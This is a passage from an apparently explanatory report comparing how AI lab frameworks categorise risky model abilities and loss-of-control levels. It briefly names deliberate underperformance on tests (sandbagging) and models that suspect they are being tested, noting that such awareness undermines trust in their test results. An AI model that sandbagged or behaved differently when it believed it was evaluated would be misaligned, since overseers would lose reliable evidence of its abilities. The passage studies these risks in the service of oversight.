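| Self-location | No category of its own, but deliberate underperformance on tests is a research category | Part of loss of control |
| Long-horizon planning | Research category, as long-range autonomy | Part of loss of control |
| World-model maintenance | Not listed | Not listed |
| Persuasion | No longer tracked | Harmful manipulation, without risk levels |

Separate categories can leave gaps between them. DeepMind's framework covers misuse, AI research and models with bad goals, but outside reviewers pointed out that it doesn't cover combinations, such as a person misusing a model that also has bad goals.

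Levels that combine abilities work well if the abilities rise together, but can be hard to apply if they don't. In the lowest of OpenAI's three levels for loss of control, a model does complex tasks less well than experts and shows basic situational awareness when prompted. In the highest, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and has a subtle understanding of its situation. A model that often suspects, without prompting, that it is being tested, but still can't do an employee's open-ended work, doesn't fit neatly into any of the three.

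OpenAI calls most of these levels exploratory, so it could still score the abilities separately. A high score for situational awareness would be a reason to trust the model's other test results less, and a high score for planning would be a reason to limit how long the model can work without supervision.
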